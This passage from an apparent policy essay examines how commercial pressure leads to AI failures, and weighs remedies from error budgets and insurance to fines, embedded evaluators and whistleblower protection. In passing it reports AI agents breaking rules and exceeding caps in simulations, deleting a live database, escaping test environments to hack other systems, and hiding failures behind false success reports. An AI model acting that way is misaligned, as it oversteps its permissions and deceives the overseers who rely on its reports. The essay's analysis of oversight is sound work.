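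A catalogue helps with the first step of the test because it can show that a type of failure was public knowledge. After July 2025, a company that let a coding agent change a customer's live database could hardly say that nobody had foreseen a deletion. Investigators can also use the catalogue to find similar products, then ask each company for the evidence it lacks.

### Court documents and whistleblowers

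Lawsuits can produce the best evidence for the first four steps, because courts can make companies hand over messages that employees wrote before they knew how things would turn out. The Meta messages filed in New Mexico, for example, are a more reliable record of dates than any interview two years later would have been.

But each side chooses which documents to put before the court, as Meta complained in that case. Lawsuits mostly follow serious harm, so they provide little evidence about companies that faced the same pressure and avoided harm. Many end in a settlement that leaves the facts undecided, as Apple's case over Siri did. Even when a court reaches a verdict, it decides a legal question, such as whether a company misled its customers, and may not need to decide whether a deadline caused the fault.

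Whistleblowers can provide evidence when there is no lawsuit. The emails that two OpenAI employees exchanged with executives before the Hugging Face breach document a known risk, a refusal and a commercial reason, but they don't prove that the refusal led to the breach.

An employee usually sees only part of a decision, and those who speak out may differ from colleagues who thought the decision was reasonable. Reporters can fill in some of what the employee didn't see by reading the original messages, as they did in this case. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend giving staff a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but it is still unclear how journalists or non-profits could support those staff.

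### Expert surveys

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then change their ratings. Competition between developers tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new protections. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

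Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The survey is a good reason to study competition, but the experts were judging future danger, not investigating a particular failure. They may also have relied on the same theories of racing that a researcher would want to test.

### Experiments on racing

An experiment can test whether pressure causes failures by changing only the pressure on people, but the racing experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han does not quite do this. Pairs of participants played for at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had advanced further won 100 units of the game's currency. In every round, Unsafe paid more than Safe whatever the opponent did. Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, which wiped out that player's earnings from the race. With a maximum risk of 90%,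 someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback if they won.

The researchers varied the maximum risk but not the competition. Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so no group was under less pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment can't show how much that would help. A control group could play the same game with no opponent and earn a fixed amount for each step forward.

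People tended to copy a rival's risk-taking, but the researchers describe this link as an association, not a causal effect, because the rival's last choice was partly a response to everything both players had done before. They could test for a causal effect directly by pairing people with a computer that chooses Unsafe at random.

Replacing the participants with AI models would make such experiments cheap, but the results might not apply to people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a set of AI race games between language models. Different models made different choices, and presenting the same game in a different but equivalent way could change how they played. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the game's state. The researchers call their findings exploratory.

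### Simulated audits

In a simulated audit, researchers give an AI model a realistic task and vary its instructions. This fairly tests whether pressure in a prompt affects the model, as long as the audit includes a comparison without the pressure, as Petrova and Burden's study of sales prompts did.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models as agents in simulated economic settings. When nobody asked them to break a rule, they still did so in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke rules 13.8% of the time without a request and 30.9% of the time when the user asked for a violation. An auditor who tested it only with the request might blame the request for the full 30.9%, when it accounts for about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had almost the same rate either way, and GLM-5 broke rules less often when asked.

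The version without a request still put pressure on the models. In one comparison, every model refused an explicit instruction to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it when they had only a target for financial returns. To isolate the effect of the target, a researcher would need another version without it.

These audits can help with the third step of the test. If investigators have the system prompt from a failed product and the original model is still available, they can rerun the conversation a few hundred times with and without the prompt's sales targets. The audits can't show why a company chose its instructions or launched with a model that followed them.

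### The study that would help most

Researchers could learn much more by checking, across companies, whether launches made under greater pressure led to more incidents. The main difficulty is that companies rush their most important products, which also have the most users and get the most press coverage, so those products would have more known incidents even if rushing did no harm.

A rival's surprise launch offers a partial solution because it puts sudden pressure on a team without making its product any harder to build. Researchers could compare products that were a month from launch when the rival appeared with similar products that had launched a month earlier. They would still have to allow for the publicity, since a rival's launch may bring in more users and reporters, who could then find more faults in every product.

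| Data | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|
| Planned launch dates, recorded in advance, and actual dates | To see which launches companies brought forward |
| Hours of testing, and known faults at launch | To check whether pressure reduced care |
| Number of tasks the product handled | To turn incident counts into rates |
| Incidents counted the same way at every company | To avoid penalising companies with better logs |
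| The product's abilities, permissions and customers | To compare products with similar risks |

Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to share it. The study would also have to be large. If serious failures followed 8% of rushed launches and 5% of the others, researchers would need about 1,050 launches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Major model releases are far too rare for that, so the study would have to include thousands of smaller products or measure something more common than a serious failure, such as false reports of success.

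A large company could run a smaller trial on its own. It could randomly assign 40 product teams to four groups of ten: one would get two extra weeks before launch, one would get bonuses that don't depend on the launch date, one would get both, and one would get neither. This would separate the effect of time from the effect of rewards. Outside testers who didn't know which group each team was in would then inject the same 100 faults into each product and count how many failures it reported as successes. With only 40 teams, the trial would reliably detect only large effects, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

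## Changing the incentives

Such a trial would test more time and different rewards, two remedies a company can adopt on its own. Customers, courts, insurers, governments and rivals can also change the incentives. In the inequality from the first section, a firm that considers only its own money delays a launch if s × Δp × H is greater than C. Scope limits and staged releases reduce H, the harm a failure does. The table groups the main remedies by which of the other three terms they change.

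| Term | Remedies |
|---|---|
| C, the cost of delay | Bonus and promotion rules, vetoes, error budgets, agreements between firms |
| s, the firm's share of the harm | Contracts and certification, lawsuits, insurance, public enforcement |
| Δp, how much testing and safeguards lower the chance of failure | Outside assessors, protection for whistleblowers |

### Bonuses, vetoes and error budgets

A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date loses money if the launch is delayed, but usually loses nothing when a customer loses a hotel room. The simplest remedy is to stop tying the bonus to the launch date. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this can work better than adding a safety bonus, because a safety bonus also has to depend on something the company can measure.

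In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed 11 people. Transocean still called 2010 its best year ever for safety and paid its executives safety bonuses, because its overall injury statistics had improved. An AI company that paid bonuses for a low number of reported incidents could also end up rewarding staff for safety in a year with a disaster, and would give them a reason not to report incidents.

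Promotion panels can use judgement, unlike a bonus formula. They can ask a candidate for an example of a fault they found before launch, a rollback they rehearsed or a release they postponed, and ask colleagues whether the work was good. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. Deng and colleagues found almost no controlled experiments, so it is hard to know how well such changes work.

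A veto gives the launch decision to someone who doesn't lose money from a delay. That person may refuse too often, because they don't gain from a launch either. If an assistant would save 50,000 customers ten minutes a week, those customers would lose about 33,000 hours to a four-week delay. The veto holder should have to record that lost time next to the risk, and the company should check a year later whether the refusals were worth it.

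An error budget settles many of these arguments in advance. Google engineers described the method in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. The company sets a reliability target below 100% and treats the permitted failures as a budget. A product team can launch features as fast as it likes while budget remains. When the budget runs out, the team stops launching and works on reliability until the product meets its target again.

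For example, the travel assistant makes 3,000 hotel changes a day, and the company wants 99.8% of them to be correct. Over 30 days that allows 180 wrong changes. The assistant normally makes three mistakes a day, so it has used 30 of the 180 after ten days. The team then releases a feature that raises the number of mistakes to 15 a day, which uses up the remaining 150 by day 20. The team then has to withdraw the feature and stop releasing new ones. The month ends with 210 wrong changes instead of the 330 there would have been without the rule.

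The freeze gives the team more reason to be careful, because releasing a risky feature early may now block the next three. A week spent on failure handling therefore protects the team's own schedule. But a wrong seat and a leaked passport each count as one failure against the budget, so severe failures need a separate rule. Someone outside the team should also count the failures, by comparing the assistant's changes with the hotels' records. Otherwise, the team could stay within its budget by hiding them. The method comes from web services, where an engineer can easily tell that a page didn't load. It's less suited to faults such as sycophancy, which people have to judge.

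### Agreements between rivals

A company can reduce how much a delay hurts its own staff, but not how many sales it loses to a competitor. Each of the two firms in the first section would wait only if the other did, and both would gain from an agreement to wait.

Firms can also agree on minimum standards without agreeing on dates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI has also presented its outside assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. The two companies give their evaluators quite different access, so the promise can be interpreted in very different ways.

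Competition law limits what firms can agree to without government involvement. An agreement between rivals to delay their products restricts what customers can buy, which these laws normally forbid, and a concern for safety may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association barred engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

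There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly turn a shared test from a minimum into a maximum by agreeing not to test for anything else.

It is safer for a government to set the standard or authorise a pause, after hearing from customers and small firms as well as the leading developers. Companies can also exchange information about faults and attacks without discussing prices or launch dates. A shared standard should leave each firm free to exceed it.

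A joint delay harms customers more than one firm's delay, because they can't turn to a competitor. Common standards can also favour large firms. A $2 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.02% of that revenue, but costs a start-up with $5 million in revenue 40%. Applying a standard only to dangerous capabilities or permissions can reduce this problem, though small size should not exempt a company that builds something dangerous. Any agreement also doesn't bind firms that don't sign it, including those in other countries, and they may gain from the signatories' restraint.

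### Contracts and certificates

Corporate customers can raise s without waiting for a law. The travel company's clients could require a record of every action on their travellers' bookings, notice of any model change, and a limit on failures with a penalty for exceeding it.

The effect of a penalty depends on which failures it covers. Of the two hypothetical assistants compared earlier, A reported 80 failures and hid 20, while B reported 10 and hid 90. If a contract charged $150 for every reported failure, the penalty would be $12,000 for A and $1,500 for B, which would reward hiding failures. If it instead charged $150 for every hidden failure found by checking the hotels' records, the penalty would be $3,000 for A and $13,500 for B.

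A large customer can get a supplier to improve a product for other customers too. In 2023 the US State Department used detailed logs to discover that hackers had broken into its Microsoft email. Microsoft sold such logs only with a more expensive plan, but after pressure from the government it agreed to provide many of them to other customers at no extra charge. A ten-person firm could not have negotiated that change, and a hotel harmed by an AI assistant's mistakes has no contract to negotiate with the assistant's supplier.

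Certification could help buyers who can't run their own checks, but a certificate's value depends on the inspection behind it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI systems, so a certified company could have excellent procedures and still sell an assistant that hides most of its failures.

Weak certification can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that websites with the best-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the lenient certifier accepted them.

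This problem of compliance without substance affects laws as well as certificates. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators put substantive accountability ahead of following procedures. For the travel assistant, that would mean asking for the measured rate of false confirmations and the bookings checked to calculate it, instead of a policy document about measuring it.

### Lawsuits

An early ruling on a chatbot's mistake involved Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

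In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

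The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. Its reasoning still applies easily to a newer assistant, since the company chose to put the chatbot on its website. But few customers will go to a tribunal over C$650, roughly the damages in this case before interest and fees. If a chatbot's misleading answers cost 1,000 people that amount each and ten sued successfully, the company would pay C$6,500 in damages for C$650,000 of harm, so lawsuits alone would give it an s of only 1%.

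Lawsuits over deaths involve much larger sums and harder questions of cause. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Settlements compensate families and give other companies a reason to take care, but they don't establish what a safe design would have been or whether the chatbot caused the death.

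The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in August 2025 over Adam Raine's death, cites commercial pressure. It alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. The allegation about testing is unproven. To prove it, the family would need launch records showing the original test plan, the new dates and the messages in which someone changed them.

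Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), three BakerHostetler lawyers writing in *USA Trends and Developments*, use invented cases to describe how a jury might see such records. In one, a company has filters, usage limits and prompts that refer users to help, but leaves them off by default to make signing up easier. Its data shows that people use the product less when they can see the safeguards. After the product harms a vulnerable user, the family's lawyers show the jury the emails, the A/B test results, and a comparison of what the company released with what it could have released.

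Ulmer and colleagues warn that jurors may judge an engineering decision with hindsight. This concern is reasonable, because jurors in a trial about one rejected safeguard may hear little about the forty the company adopted. The prospect of a trial can also make people write less down. An engineer who has heard that companies lose lawsuits because of emails may mention a fault only in conversation, and the colleague who could have fixed it never finds out. In that case, liability raises s but lowers Δp.

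US law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports on transport accidents as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying evidence remains available to the parties. A similar rule for AI incidents could keep the conclusions of a safety investigation out of such lawsuits while leaving the original logs and emails available. Requiring companies to keep logs also helps, because it reduces how much they can gain by keeping quiet.

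### Insurance

Insurance can make a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes either more careful or less careful. In the first section's example, a $12 million delay avoids $24 million of expected harm. If the firm can pay for only a quarter of the $400 million loss, waiting reduces its own expected losses by $6 million, less than the delay costs, so it launches.

Suppose an insurer covers the full $400 million. If the insurer can verify the extra testing and cuts the premium by $24 million for a firm that does it, the firm will wait. If the premium is the same either way, the firm saves nothing by waiting, so it has even less reason to wait than it had without insurance. Economists call this loss of care moral hazard.

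Trout examines when insurers overcome the tendency of insured firms to take less care. Insurers can help most with catastrophic harm to outsiders, where market forces are weakest. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for rare disasters, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have made them more careful. Insurance against wrong hotel bookings therefore probably wouldn't improve the travel assistant much.

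The type of insurer matters too. Most of the success stories Trout found involve mutuals, which are owned by the firms they insure and so gain directly when those firms have fewer accidents. Specialist insurers can also do well. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts each station's premium to what the inspectors find. Insurers in a market with many competitors may do less to make their customers safer, since a rival can then offer those customers a lower price.

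Trout also prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under the usual negligence rule, courts tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry would then have reason to bring the worst firms up to the common standard, but much less reason to raise that standard.

These conditions are unlikely to arise on their own. Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. The requirement would rule out insurers owned by the one company they insure, because the risk would stay with that company.

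The most serious danger is that an insurer reduces lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers for their customers, and that these lawyers buried damaging information. Clear, strict liability would reduce the gain from such tactics because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

Pricing is another difficulty. In Trout's case studies, insurers priced risks they understood in outline, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well. Risks they had not thought of, such as the September 2001 attacks and long business closures during the pandemic, led to ruinous losses or a sudden shortage of cover. Trout correctly replies that markets and governments didn't foresee those events either, but this supports insurance as one safeguard among several, since some of the worst AI failures could be ones that nobody has priced.

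### Fines and investigations

A government can add a penalty to the harm that a firm already pays for. The firm in the first section that bears 30% of the harm is $4.8 million worse off if it waits. Waiting makes a failure 6 percentage points less likely, so an expected fine of $80 million per failure would be just enough to change its decision. If the regulator fines only one failure in four, the fine has to be $320 million.

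In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The answers would help an investigator decide whether commercial pressure had weakened a safeguard.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A drawback is that a company that breaks a detailed, published safety promise is easier to accuse of deception than one that never made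 a promise.

The European Commission has more direct powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. That would be enough to change the decision in the example above, even if the Commission imposed it after only one failure in four.

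On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for what its product does once it is on sale but not for a breach during testing. That would give companies less reason to spend money on making tests secure.

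### Assessors inside the companies

Regulators fine a company after a failure, while an outside assessor may find the fault in time to prevent one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to alerts, which an outsider with access only to the model can't examine.

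In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. The table compares the five arrangements.

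| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, and decides what falls into them |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
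| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had already published a disagreement with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

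The redactions can still remove most of what a reader would need to check such a judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

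Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it may make the world safer, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and the stated reason doesn't show which mattered more. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable, however. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

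OpenAI's terms are mostly narrower. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access its staff have is not comparable. They have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months.

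Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

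The limits matter because the warnings before the Hugging Face breach came from staff, and an assessor who can't read Slack or talk freely to employees could easily have missed them. The ban on publishing results about internal models also leaves a serious gap, because it would have covered the prototype that did most of the damage. Transluce's full findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

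Some of the restrictions have a good purpose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before publication, which is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Unlike a product team, the assessors can also describe the limits of their own work. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

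A harder objection is that the companies choose their own inspectors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

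METR's published disagreement is evidence that it won't approve whatever Anthropic does, but METR can't stop a launch, and Anthropic could end the arrangement after an embarrassing report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of dependence, but it still relies on OpenAI for access. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to access. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a law guarantees those things, the assessors add useful evidence, but the company still decides whether to act on it.

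### Protecting employees who report problems

Employees often learn of a problem before any assessor does, but they have more to lose by reporting it. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, also bars them from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but don't have to prove it.

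Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its response and pass reports to its directors at least every quarter. A report may still not lead to any action, but directors who have received it can't later say they weren't told about the problem.

The law leaves out many people and many kinds of harm. It may protect a researcher who manages catastrophic risks and sees agents escaping a test environment, but not a salesperson who hears about the same escape. An engineer at the travel company who finds hundreds of hidden booking errors would have to rely on other laws, because the company doesn't train large models and the errors aren't catastrophic.

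Companies have a legitimate objection to broader protection, since an employee could publish a model's security flaws or customers' conversations and call it whistleblowing. A law can address much of this concern by naming officials who may receive confidential material and must keep it secret. It would also make cases like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers easier to judge, and employees would know in advance which disclosures could get them fired.
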